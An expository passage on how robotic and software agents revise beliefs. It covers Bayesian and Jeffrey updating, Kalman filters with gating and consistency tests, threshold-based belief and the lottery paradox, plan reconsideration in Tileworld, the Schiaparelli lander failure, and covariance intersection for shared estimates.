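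A source can also supply a ranking of states instead of a sentence. *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (2025) shows that exactly one way of revising one complete ordering by another meets three conditions, including that the revised ordering keeps every strict preference in the incoming one. This result doesn't cover sources that can compare only some of the states, so the paper also develops a more general framework.

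### Replaying the log in another order

A programmer can test for unwanted order effects by taking reports from a period when nothing changed, such as a night when the building was locked, and running them through the revision function in several orders. If the final beliefs differ, the robot's beliefs depend on the order in which its sensors responded. Reports from a busy morning won't work, because "the door is open" followed by "the door is closed" should lead to a different belief than the reverse order.

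The test should compare the rankings as well as the beliefs, since a difference below rank 0 stays hidden until a later percept contradicts what the robot believes. The same fault can make two robots disagree about which doors are open if a slow network delivers the same messages to them in different orders. Sorting messages by observation time before revising removes that disagreement, provided each robot waits for late messages or goes back and revises again when they arrive.

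## Revising degrees of belief with probability

A ranking shows that a closed door would be more surprising than an open one, but not how often the door is closed. If the designer knows from past records that the door is open on 95 mornings in 100, the robot can store 0.95 as the probability that the door is open and revise it with each reading.

The robot also needs a sensor model, an assumption about how likely each reading is in each state of the world. Suppose the door sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the door is open or closed. Over 1,000 mornings, the door is open on 950, and the sensor wrongly reports "closed" on 190 of those. The door is closed on the other 50, and the sensor correctly reports "closed" on 40. The robot therefore receives 230 reports of "closed", and the door is open for 190 of them, or 83 per cent.

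Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting. Let *r* be the report "closed", and let P(o | r) be the probability that the door is open given that report. The probability that the door is open and the sensor reports "closed" equals both P(o | r) P(r) and P(r | o) P(o). Setting these equal and dividing by P(r) gives

P(o | r) = P(r | o) P(o) / P(r)

where P(r) = P(r | o) P(o) + P(r | ¬o) P(¬o). For the first report, this is 0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 0.19 / 0.23. Revising every probability in this way is called Bayesian conditioning.

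The robot uses the result as its starting point for the next report. A report of "closed" is four times as likely if the door is closed as if it is open, so each such report divides the odds that the door is open by four.

| Reports of "closed" | Odds of open to closed | Probability that the door is open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 19 to 4 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 19 to 16 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 19 to 64 | 0.23 |

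An agent that accepts the first report believes that the door is closed when there is an 83 per cent chance that it is open. If the agent takes one reading each morning and always believes the sensor, it will be wrong on 200 mornings in 1,000. An agent that ignored the sensor and always assumed the door was open would be wrong on only 50.

The calculation assumes that the sensor's errors are independent. With the smeared sensor described earlier, the probability would stay at 0.83 after the second and third reports.

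### Two meanings of "80 per cent"

Suppose that a vision program sends the robot the message "closed, 80 per cent". This could mean that the program is right 80 per cent of the time, in which case the robot should use Bayes' rule. Or it could mean that, all things considered, the robot should now give a closed door a probability of 0.8. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for the second case. If the probability of *e* changes to *q*, the new probability of any other sentence *a* is

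P′(a) = P(a | e) q + P(a | ¬e) (1 − q)

Let *e* be "the door is closed", and suppose the route is clear 98 per cent of the time when the door is open and never when it is closed. The message lowers the probability that the door is open from 0.95 to 0.2, so the probability of a clear route falls from 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93, to 0.2 × 0.98, or about 0.20.

Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probabilities of all the closed-door states by one factor and those of all the open-door states by another, so P(a | e) and P(a | ¬e) stay the same. If the same message arrives again, nothing changes, because the probability of *e* is already 0.8. Delgrande contrasts this with a light sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time. An agent with no prior opinion about the light gives "on" a probability of 0.8 after one report and about 0.94 after two. Under Jeffrey's rule, repeated inputs of 0.8 would leave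 the probability at 0.8.

*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) suggests that Jeffrey's rule corrects a belief, while the Bayesian treatment of uncertain evidence, which it credits to Judea Pearl, improves one. It also points out that Bayesian updates give the same result in any order, while Jeffrey's do not. If the robot receives "closed, 80 per cent" and then "open, 70 per cent", Jeffrey's rule gives a probability of 0.7 that the door is open. If the reports arrive in the opposite order, the probability is 0.2. For plausibility ranks, the counterpart of Jeffrey's rule is Spohn's conditionalization, which also depends on the order of reports.

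A designer therefore has to find out whether a source's probabilities already include prior knowledge. If the vision program's 80 per cent allows for the door usually being open, a robot that combined it with its own prior by Bayes' rule would count the prior twice. If the figure reflects only what is in the picture, using Jeffrey's rule would discard the prior. According to *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024), when there are several pieces of evidence, the difference between the two rules is whether the agent assumes that the pieces are independent.

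### Predicting and correcting

Bayes' rule by itself does not account for the door moving. A Bayes filter accounts for such changes by repeating two steps. Let b(s) be the probability the agent gives to state *s*, *a* the action it takes, and *z* the reading that follows.

- Predict: b⁻(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)
- Correct: b(s′) = η P(z | s′) b⁻(s′)

The first formula adds up the probabilities of all the ways of reaching the new state *s′* from an earlier state *s*. The second is Bayes' rule, where η makes the probabilities add up to 1. Prediction corresponds to what the logical theory calls update, and correction corresponds to what it calls revision.

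Suppose the robot has received three "closed" reports and now presses a button that opens a closed door nine times in ten. Prediction raises the probability of an open door from 0.23 to 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.9, or about 0.92. If the sensor then reports "closed" again, correction lowers it to about 0.75. The robot still believes the door is probably open, because a wrong reading is more likely than a failed button.

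The distribution b is also called a belief state, especially in work on partially observable Markov decision processes, which model an agent that must choose actions without seeing the state of the world directly. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. If each sensor reading also depends only on the current state and the latest action, the agent can discard its past readings and keep only b, as it could with plausibility ranks. Its policy assigns an action to each belief state.

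An agent that stores a probability, rather than just "undecided", can work out whether another observation is worth the time. Suppose a robot's trip takes one minute through the door if it is open, six if the robot finds it closed and has to turn back, and three if the robot takes a detour from the start. After two reports of "closed", the probability that the door is open is 0.54. Going to the door would take 3.3 minutes on average, so the detour is faster on average. But another reading takes only six seconds. If it says "open", the probability rises to 0.83 and the robot should go to the door; if it says "closed", the robot should take the detour. Looking again and then choosing takes about 2.5 minutes on average, which is faster than taking the detour immediately.

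An agent often can't compute the best policy exactly, because even two states allow infinitely many belief states. Tracking the probabilities can also take a lot of computation. In the gold-mining simulation described earlier, each miner scans nine cells with four possible contents each, which gives 4⁹, or 262,144, states and about 69 billion transition probabilities for a single action. Coelho and Nogueira avoided this by treating the cells separately, so that a cell's new content depends only on the action and the old contents of that cell and its neighbours. They put the filter in front of Jason's belief revision function, where it replaces each reading with the most probable content of the cell. The team with the filter gathered clearly more gold than a team that ran the same agent programs without it.

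### A Kalman filter with a gate

A distance can have infinitely many values, so the robot can't list a probability for each. With a Kalman filter, the robot instead assumes that its uncertainty and the sensor's errors follow bell curves, so it needs to store only an estimate and a variance, which is the average squared error it expects in that estimate.

Suppose the robot predicts that it is 10 m from the door, with a variance of 0.25, and its range sensor also has a variance of 0.25. The sensor returns 10.6 m. The filter takes four steps:

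1. Find the innovation, the difference between the reading and the prediction: 10.6 − 10 = 0.6.
2. Find the variance to expect in that difference by adding the two variances: 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.
3. Divide the prediction's variance by this sum to get the gain, the share of the difference to accept: 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.
4. Move the estimate by that share, to 10 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 10.3 m, and reduce the prediction's variance by the same share, to 0.125.

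If the robot then drives one metre towards the door, it predicts a distance of 9.3 m. The variance grows again, because its wheels may have slipped.

Before the third step, many filters apply a gate, a test that rejects readings too far from the prediction. The test value is the squared innovation divided by the innovation's expected variance. If the filter's assumptions are right, this value follows a chi-square distribution and is below 3.84 for 95 per cent of readings. With 3.84 as the limit, the reading of 10.6 m passes, because its value is 0.36 / 0.5 = 0.72. A reading of 13 m gives 9 / 0.5 = 18, so the filter rejects it and keeps its prediction. With these variances, the gate accepts readings between about 8.6 and 11.4 m.

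Without the gate, the reading of 13 m would have moved the estimate to 11.5 m and still reduced the variance to 0.125. The variance falls by the same amount whatever the reading, so the estimate would have become more certain after a reading that is almost impossible under the filter's assumptions.

The gate's limit is a compromise, since at 95 per cent it rejects one good reading in 20. The positioning system in *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025) uses 99 per cent, which for a single distance would raise the limit to 6.63. *NDKF* (2025) describes a softer alternative, in which the filter keeps the suspicious reading but multiplies the sensor's assumed variance. If the robot raised that variance from 0.25 to 4 for the reading of 13 m, the estimate would move only to about 10.2 m. A gate can also reject true readings when the prediction is wrong, which the next section covers.

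### Testing whether the stated uncertainty is right

The gate can be calculated without the true distance, as *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) points out, because it uses only values the filter has already calculated. A test of the filter itself doesn't require the true distance either. If the stated variances are right, the test value should average 1 for a single distance, or *m* for a reading of *m* numbers. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) divides the average by *m* so that the target is always 1. A higher result means that the filter is overconfident or its estimates are biased, and a lower one means that it is too cautious.

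For example, if the range sensor's true variance is 1 but the filter assumes 0.25, and the prediction's variance is right, the innovations have a variance of 1.25 where the filter expects 0.5, so the test value averages 2.5. A single value of 2.5 would be unremarkable, but if the filter's variances were right, the average of 100 independent readings should fall between about 0.74 and 1.30 95 per cent of the time. The test can't show which variance is wrong, because a prediction with a true variance of 1 and an accurate sensor model would produce the same average.

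A gate distorts this test by removing the largest values. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) calculates that, for readings made up of two numbers and a gate at 95 per cent, the test values of accepted readings average 1.685 in a perfectly tuned filter, instead of the usual target of 2. By the same calculation, the average for the robot's single distance reading should be about 0.76 instead of 1. A programmer who compared these averages with the usual targets would conclude that the filter was too cautious and lower its variances, which would narrow the gate and reject more good readings.

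Or simulated this with 1,200 runs of 120 steps each. A filter that tuned its sensor variance towards the usual target settled at about 0.80 times the true value, while one that used the corrected target settled at 1.04 times the true value. The first filter accepted 91.0 per cent of the readings and the second accepted 93.9 per cent. The first had larger position errors on average, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the effect on accuracy is less certain than the effect on tuning.

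### The lottery paradox

To follow a plan such as "if the door is open, drive through", an agent has to decide whether the door is open, so its designer needs a rule for turning probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs.

The strictest rule is to believe only what has a probability of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* reports Gärdenfors's proof that an agent that follows this rule satisfies all the AGM postulates when it conditions on evidence with a prior probability above zero. But conditioning can never lower a probability of 1, so the agent can never give up a belief. It should also accept a bet that wins a dollar if one of its beliefs is true and loses a million dollars if that belief is false.

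The obvious alternative is to believe whatever is probable enough, such as anything with a probability of at least 0.95. Philosophers call this the Lockean thesis. Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that it leads to contradictions. His example was a lottery, but the same problem arises if a guard tells the robot that exactly one of 100 doors is locked, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each door has a 0.99 probability of being unlocked, so the robot believes of each one that it is unlocked. It also believes the guard. These 101 beliefs form a minimal conflict set, although none of them is unreasonable. Raising the threshold to 0.999 doesn't help, because the problem returns in a building with enough doors.

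Kyburg's own reply was that an agent needn't believe a conjunction just because it believes each part. According to *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), an agent that reasons this way can say flatly that a given ticket will lose, but when asked whether two given tickets will both lose, it may say that it doesn't know and give the probability. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) likewise finds nothing paradoxical in giving a conjunction a lower probability than its parts. If ten doors are each open with an independent probability of 0.95, the probability that all ten are open is only 0.60, so the robot shouldn't believe that a route through all of them is clear. But agent programs usually check a plan's conditions one at a time, so if the robot believes of each door that it is open, it would start a plan that requires all ten to be open.

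Others kept conjunction and added exceptions to the threshold. In 2002, Igor Douven proposed an exception that blocks belief in any member of a set whose members undermine one another, as the 100 beliefs about the doors do. Kevin Korb had already found an example that defeats rules of this kind. It starts with any uncertain belief, such as "the battery is charged", and forms for each door the sentence "the battery is not charged or this door is unlocked". Each of these sentences is highly probable. Together with the battery belief, they imply that all the doors are unlocked, so they undermine one another too. The exception therefore blocks the battery belief and, by the same argument, every other uncertain belief.

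Hannes Leitgeb responds by requiring stability. Roughly, the conjunction of an agent's beliefs must stay probable whatever the agent learns, as long as the new information doesn't contradict it. If the robot learned that either door 1 or door 2 was the locked one, the probability that door 1 is unlocked would fall to 0.5, so the robot shouldn't now believe that door 1 is unlocked. Requiring stability avoids the contradiction, but can leave an agent with very few beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who thinks a patient will live exactly one month with probability 1/2, two months with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. She is more than 99.9 per cent sure that he will die within a year, but believing it would violate the stability requirement.

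Lin and Kelly compare the possible answers with one another instead. Their agent rules out an answer if some other answer is more than *t* times as probable. If *t* is 1,023, the doctor can believe that the patient will live at most ten months. The robot still has no opinion about which door is locked, because all 100 answers are equally probable.

Even if an agent avoids contradictions, high probability may not be enough for belief. Silva discusses the problem of merely statistical evidence in *The Lockean Thesis*. In a well-known version, a bus has hit a parked car. In one case, the evidence is that 90 per cent of the buses in town are blue. In the other, a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time says that the bus was blue. The probability that the bus was blue is 0.9 in both cases, but many people would believe the witness and not the statistic. The distinction hardly matters for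 a robot choosing a route, but it would matter more if the robot had to report who had damaged the door.

### When a threshold is safe

Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, work out exactly when threshold beliefs include all their logical consequences. One of their examples has four states with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, which could describe the door and the route:

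| State | Probability |
|---|---|
| Open, clear | 0.60 |
| Closed, not clear | 0.30 |
| Open, not clear | 0.05 |
| Closed, clear | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.65, the robot believes that the door is open (0.65) and that the route is clear (0.65), but not that both are true (0.60). With a threshold of 0.6, it believes that both are true, and with 0.9, it believes only that the route is clear exactly when the door is open. At 0.6 and 0.9, the robot believes the conjunction of any two of its beliefs, because each state it keeps is more probable than all the rejected states put together.

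This condition is harder to meet when an agent is undecided about many things. Flaminio and colleagues prove that if *n* states remain possible, their total probability must be greater than n/(n + 1). A robot with no opinion about ten doors has at least 1,024 states left, so its beliefs would need a probability above 0.999.

### Delgrande's construction and the AGM postulates

Delgrande's method applies the threshold to a set of the most probable states instead of to each sentence. If several states tie, the agent includes all of them in the set or none. Its beliefs can't contradict each other because they are all true in at least one state. In the building with one locked door, all 100 states tie, so the robot believes the guard and has no opinion about any particular door.

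With a threshold of 0.9, the robot in the first example starts out believing that the door is open. It becomes undecided after one report of "closed" and stays undecided after the second and third. After the fourth, the probability that the door is closed is 0.93, so the robot believes that it is closed.

The table compares this method with a threshold on each sentence, for an agent that conditions on the new sentence itself.

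| Postulate | Delgrande's method | Threshold on each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Yes | No |
| Success | Only after enough reports | Yes |
| Inclusion | No | Yes |
| Vacuity | No | No |
| Consistency | Yes | No |
| Extensionality | Yes, if reports are equally reliable | Yes |

Delgrande's method violates Success because the agent conditions on a report that may be wrong. The failure of Inclusion is stranger. Suppose the threshold is 0.97 and the robot gives these probabilities to the door and the lift:

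- door open, lift working: 0.96
- door open, lift broken: 0.02
- door closed, lift working: 0.01
- door closed, lift broken: 0.01

The robot needs the first two states to reach 0.97, so it believes that the door is open and has no opinion about the lift. A report from a source that is right 80 per cent of the time then confirms that the door is open. The first state rises to about 0.975 and reaches the threshold alone, so the robot also starts to believe that the lift works, although the report was only about the door. Delgrande suggests keeping every state that the agent already considered possible and that fits the new report. This restores Inclusion and Superexpansion, but not Vacuity or Subexpansion.

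Only the third of the four Darwiche-Pearl postulates holds. The probabilities keep their order in all the required ways, but the other three postulates fail because the states behind the agent's beliefs are all treated as equally plausible even when their probabilities differ.

If the probability of a false report is tiny even compared with the probabilities of the states, the method becomes lexicographic revision and satisfies all the AGM postulates. This suggests that lexicographic revision is appropriate for a robot when its sensor's errors are rarer than anything it might have to learn from the sensor.

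Vacuity fails for both methods in the table, and an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why. Someone assigns a probability of 0.6 to Alice owning the Ford outside, 0.3 to Bob owning it, and 0.1 to nobody in the office owning it. Her threshold for belief is 0.8, so she believes that Alice or Bob owns it. She then learns that Alice doesn't. This is consistent with her beliefs, so Vacuity requires her to conclude that Bob does. But the probability that Bob owns it is now 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, which is below her threshold, so she drops the belief that one of them owns it. That seems reasonable, since most of her support for that belief came from the possibility that Alice owned the car.

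A policy for revising yes-or-no beliefs tracks conditioning if it gives the same result as revising the probabilities and then deriving beliefs from them. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, reports Kelly and Lin's proof that, under plausible assumptions, no AGM policy does this. Revision based on Leitgeb's stability rule does track conditioning, as does a policy that Lin and Kelly built on their odds rule, but both violate AGM postulates. If a robot runs AGM revision beside a Bayes filter, the two can therefore disagree, and the robot's designer has to decide which one to correct.

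### Choosing between logic and probability

Probability is the better choice when the designer has data. The designer can estimate how often a door sensor is wrong from a few weeks of readings checked by hand, and can use the averaged test value to check whether a filter's variances are about right. There may be no data for rare events, such as builders knocking through a wall, but the designer can still judge such an event more surprising than a closed door, and that judgment is enough for a ranking.

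Revising probabilities sometimes takes less computation than revising a belief base, and sometimes more. A Kalman filter for one distance needs a few multiplications per reading, while a full check of a large belief base for consistency can take exponential time. But a full table of probabilities doubles in size with every yes-or-no fact added. In *Managing Different Sources of Uncertainty in a BDI Framework*, Bauters, McAreavey and colleagues observe that BDI agents depend on fast reactions, while most theories of uncertainty take little account of computing time. They address this by dividing an agent's beliefs into parts that don't affect each other, such as the fuel in a car and the weather, and limiting the sentences that each part may contain. Each part can then use the theory of uncertainty that suits it.

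Logical methods make it easier to explain a decision. A robot that stores justifications can report that it took the detour because the route was blocked, and that it believed the route was blocked because the door was closed. A robot with a probability of 0.23 can list how much each report changed the odds, but the list becomes hard to follow when it covers hundreds of readings and several connected facts.

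Yes-or-no beliefs also suit rules and plans better. AgentSpeak chooses a plan by matching its conditions against stored sentences, and Coelho and Nogueira point out that this matching would no longer make sense if a probability distribution replaced the sentences. Their two-layer design uses probability only to clean up the percepts, so the plans stay unchanged. They acknowledge that the two layers can become inconsistent, for example if the symbolic layer still contains a belief to which the filter now assigns a low probability.

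In such a design, the right threshold depends on what the robot will do with the belief. With the travel times above, going to the door is worthwhile whenever the probability that it is open exceeds 0.6. The robot might need a probability of 0.95 before promising a customer that the parcel will arrive by noon. If it stores only a yes-or-no belief about the door, the programmer has to choose one threshold for both purposes, so it is safer to store the probability too and use a separate threshold for each plan.

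## How beliefs influence later observations

The robot's beliefs also affect its later percepts. They determine where it drives and so what it can see, they help turn a sensor reading into a sentence about the world, and a gate uses them to reject some readings. A false belief can therefore prevent the robot from getting or accepting the observations that would correct it.

### Choosing where to look

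Suppose door 12 was locked last month, and the robot now assigns a probability of 0.05 to the door being unlocked. With the travel times used earlier (one minute through the door, three by the detour, six if the robot has to turn back), it takes the detour. It doesn't pass door 12 on the way, so the probability stays at 0.05. If the caretaker has since unlocked the door for good, the robot will lose two minutes on every trip, and none of its observations will contradict its beliefs.

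The calculation changes if the robot considers later trips too. Trying the door adds three minutes to this trip if it is locked, which is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 minutes on average. If the door is unlocked, the robot saves two minutes on this trip and on every later one, so over *n* trips it saves 0.05 × 2*n* = 0.1*n* minutes on average. If the lock never changes, trying the door once is worthwhile for a robot with at least 29 trips to make, which is about three days of work at ten trips a day.

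Trying the door is a sensing action, which an agent takes to learn something. Other examples are turning a camera and asking another robot. Pryor and Collins, in *Information Gathering as a Planning Task*, treat getting information as a task that an agent plans like any other. The robot can then compare "find out about door 12" with its deliveries by how much time and battery charge each uses.

Information is less useful if it soon goes out of date. If the caretaker decides each morning whether to lock door 12, the result of a test helps with ten trips at most. The test then saves one minute on average, which is less than it takes. In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) study a simulated agent with a similar problem. Each day it has to find its way from home to food, past barriers, with poor information about its own location, and both the food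 and the barriers may have moved overnight. The researchers point out that learning has to be fast enough to be useful.

### How often to reconsider a plan

A new belief affects where the robot goes only when the robot reconsiders its plan. If it reconsiders too rarely, it keeps following a route based on old beliefs. If it reconsiders after every step, it spends much of its time planning.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff tested this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and later vanish. The agent scores points by reaching holes in time. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before reconsidering. "Bold" agents finished each plan before making another, while "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step. They measured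 effectiveness as the share of available points the agent scored.

All the agents did worse as the world changed faster. In slowly changing worlds, bold agents beat cautious ones, which wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. In quickly changing worlds where planning took little time, cautious agents did better, because bold agents kept heading for holes that had already vanished. A bold agent improved if it also reconsidered its plan whenever its target disappeared.

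In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and could choose between several kinds of goal. She combined 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination, or 7,854 in all. As the world sped up, the most committed agent's advantage over the least committed one first grew and then shrank, but never became negative. The difference was not statistically significant in the slowest world, where scores varied widely, or in the fastest, where both agents failed at nearly everything.

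Pollack explains the rise and fall by two effects. In a faster world, an agent loses more by spending time reasoning, which favours commitment. But it also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so it loses more when it ignores a good opportunity. Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, she found no speed at which the cautious agent won. One likely reason is that even her committed agents could interrupt a plan for an option that looked important enough.

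An agent can also decide while acting when to reconsider. *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, by Schut and Wooldridge, describes an agent that estimates how much stopping to think would improve its next action, then subtracts a penalty for the time used. It reconsiders only if the result is positive. Suppose reconsidering takes the robot 0.1 minutes and a better route would save two minutes. With a 4 per cent chance of finding one, the expected saving is 0.08 minutes, so the robot should keep driving. With a 10 per cent chance, the expected saving is 0.2 minutes, so it should stop and think. In Schut and Wooldridge's Tileworld tests, agents that used this method outperformed agents with a fixed policy.

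The method requires the agent to know how its environment changes, and Schut and Wooldridge assume that the pattern of change stays the same. If the robot wrongly believes that doors hardly ever change, it will rarely reconsider its routes, so it will rarely visit the doors that would show it was wrong. A general rule is also hard to find. Cariani objects in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that existing proposals are either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute.

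### How Schiaparelli misread its altitude

On 19 October 2016, the European Space Agency's test lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars. Its radar was working, but its computer had a false belief about which way the lander was pointing, and so interpreted the radar readings to mean that the lander was below the ground. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), the ESA inspector general who chaired the inquiry, describes what happened in *ExoMars 2016*.

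The computer tracked the lander's orientation by adding up the rotation rates from an inertial measurement unit. The parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The lander then began to swing back and forth about two and a half times a second. One of its rotation rates exceeded the highest value the unit could measure, and the unit raised a flag to signal this.

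The project team believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted about a second. Throughout that second, the software calculated the lander's attitude as if it were turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, when it was swinging back and forth. The resulting estimate was off by about 165 degrees, which put the lander almost upside down. At the same rate, a 15-millisecond flag would have caused an error of only about 2.5 degrees.

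The swinging soon died down, but the error stayed in the estimate. When the radar came on, it correctly measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. To get the altitude, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the angle between the axis and the vertical. For a lander hanging upright, the cosine is close to 1, so a distance of 4 km means an altitude of about 4 km. At the estimated angle of 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97, so the same distance gives an altitude of −3.9 km.

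| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The computer triggers the parachute |
| 14:46:03 | The lander drops its front heat shield |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts using the radar despite the failed consistency check |
| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its back shell and parachute |
| 14:46:51 | The braking thrusters fire |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters switch off |
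| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 m/s |

The software did check whether the changes in speed and altitude calculated from the radar matched those calculated from the inertial unit. It correctly detected a conflict for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that a faulty radar would cause any such conflict, but also that the lander could not land without radar. So once a time limit had passed, the software used the radar readings anyway and kept combining them with the attitude estimate that had caused the conflict.

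The lander did not check whether its calculated attitude or altitude was possible. The negative altitude was below the limit for releasing the parachute, so the lander released it at a true altitude of about 3.7 km. The planned range was 1.2 to 0.6 km, according to Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing*. The thrusters were to stop once the lander's energy, calculated from its speed and altitude, fell below a threshold. The large negative altitude put the calculated energy below that threshold immediately, so the thrusters fired for three seconds instead of the planned 30. The lander then fell freely for 34 seconds, while its computer switched on the equipment for use on the surface.

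The check detected a conflict between the radar readings and the attitude estimate, but the designers had allowed it to reject only the radar readings. The radar echoes were evidence against the attitude estimate. If the lander had been nearly upside down, its radar would have pointed at the sky and received no echoes from the ground.

The inquiry recommended several further checks:

- whether the attitude is possible
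- whether the altitude is negative
- whether the altitude has changed impossibly fast, such as from 3.7 km to below zero in one second
- whether the downward acceleration exceeds gravity
- whether the measurements fit the timeline predicted before the flight.

Even if the lander had detected an impossible altitude, it would still have needed a way to land, so the inquiry also recommended back-up modes, such as using the radar to work out the lander's tilt. It concluded that a landing might have been possible even after the attitude error.

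The inquiry also criticised the computer models of the parachute, which had predicted much less violent swinging, and the failure to test how long the flag lasted. The landing would probably have succeeded with a 15-millisecond flag, and the inquiry thought nobody would then have discovered the other faults.

The delivery robot can make the same kind of mistake in a way that is harder to notice. If it believes it is outside door 12 when it is outside door 13, even a perfect picture of a closed door gives it a false belief about door 12, so a better camera would not help. As it drives on, each new picture gives it another belief about the wrong door.

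### A gate that rejects true readings

In the earlier Kalman filter example, the filter predicted that the robot was 10 m from the door, and its gate rejected a reading of 13 m. Now suppose the reading was right, and the prediction was wrong because the robot's wheels had slipped. The robot stands still and keeps getting readings of 13 m.

The prediction stays at 10 m because the filter ignores each reading it rejects. Its variance starts at 0.25 and grows by 0.01 at each step, to allow for movement the filter doesn't know about. The sensor's variance is also 0.25. If P is the variance of the prediction, the gate accepts a reading of 13 m when

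(13 − 10)² / (P + 0.25) ≤ 3.84

This requires P to be at least 2.09, which takes 185 steps. The filter therefore rejects 185 readings in a row before it accepts one. At ten readings a second, the robot spends more than 18 seconds with a belief that every reading contradicts. Once a reading passes, the estimate moves to about 12.7 m in a single step, because the prediction has become so uncertain.

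If the designer assumed that a stationary robot's position can't change and set the variance growth to zero, no reading of 13 m would pass. Real readings vary, so an unusually low one could. With the assumed sensor noise, one would typically pass after about 60 steps if the variance grows, whereas only about one reading in 1,600 would pass with no growth.

A wrong time label can have the same effect as wheel slip. If the robot is driving towards the door at 1 m/s and the reading arrives three seconds late, a correct measurement of 13 m reaches a filter that now predicts 10 m. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns that a filter may reject accurate measurements for this reason, especially from cameras, whose images take time to process. If the filter accepts late readings without correcting their times, the errors can build up until the estimate is far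 from the truth.

A common remedy is to limit how long the gate can reject a source. ArduPilot, autopilot software for drones and other vehicles, compares each satellite position with the one it predicts from its motion sensors. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* explains that the filter ignores positions outside the gate, but usually resets its estimate to the satellite position if the disagreement lasts about seven seconds. A separate setting controls how large the filter's uncertainty can become before it resets. A higher setting lets the filter ignore larger satellite errors, but also allows larger errors from the motion sensors and compass.

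Schiaparelli's software also had a time limit, but when the limit expired, the software kept the attitude estimate and combined it with the radar readings. ArduPilot replaces its estimate, so it stops relying on two contradictory positions.

The reset is a mistake if the satellite position is wrong. In the forum thread *EKF3*, an ArduPilot user describes a vehicle that navigated steadily by camera without a satellite signal. When the signal came back, the satellite position was sometimes wrong by about 300 m, and the filter appeared to accept it or reset towards it. An expired time limit shows only that two sources have disagreed for a while. Deciding which one to believe requires other evidence, such as a third sensor.

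Spacecraft designers leave some of these decisions to people. In *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, Carpenter and D'Souza (2025) report that NASA engineers recommend a command to override the gate and a way to reset the filter's variances without changing its estimate. If an operator reset the robot's variance to 4, the next reading of 13 m would pass the gate, with a test value of 9 / 4.25, or about 2.1. They also recommend keeping a backup trajectory that no measurement has altered since the start, so that the filter can restart from it if bad readings corrupt the main estimate.

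### Counting one report three times

A gate can make an agent ignore good evidence, but an agent can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the robot's door sensor reports "closed" once. With the sensor model used earlier, this lowers the probability that the door is open from 0.95 to 0.83. The robot tells two other robots that the door is closed, and each repeats this back as if it had seen the door itself. If the robot treats the messages as two new readings of the same quality, the probability falls to 0.54 and then to 0.23. The robot now takes the detour, although it has only one real reading and the probability should still be 0.83.

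The same fault affects networks in which agents exchange numerical estimates. Suppose two robots share one estimate of the distance to a wall, with a variance of 0.25 m². If they swap estimates and combine them as if they were independent, the variance halves to 0.125 m². After ten such exchanges it is about 0.00024 m², which implies a typical error of 1.6 cm, although their only measurement had a typical error of 50 cm. The smaller variance also narrows the gate, so the filter is more likely to reject readings that would reveal the mistake.

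A Kalman filter can combine estimates correctly if it is given the correlations between their errors. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* points out that it isn't always possible to keep track of these correlations. For example, an estimate may have passed through several robots, each of which combined it with other estimates.

Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed in 1997, combines two estimates without this information. If the estimates are x₁ and x₂ and their variances are P₁ and P₂, the combined variance P and estimate x satisfy

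P⁻¹ = ω P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹

x = P (ω P₁⁻¹ x₁ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹ x₂)

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The inverse of a variance measures how much information an estimate contains. Treating two estimates as independent adds their information together, while covariance intersection takes a weighted average. When two robots swap copies of the same estimate, the variance stays at 0.25 however often they do it.

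For a single distance, keeping the better estimate and ignoring the other gives the smallest variance. The method is more useful when each robot has different information. Suppose one robot estimates a trolley's position more accurately from east to west, and the other from north to south. P₁ and P₂ are then matrices, because each estimate has a variance in both directions.

| Estimate | East–west variance | North–south variance |
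|---|---|---|
| First robot | 1 | 4 |
| Second robot | 4 | 1 |
| Combined as if independent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Covariance intersection, ω = 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

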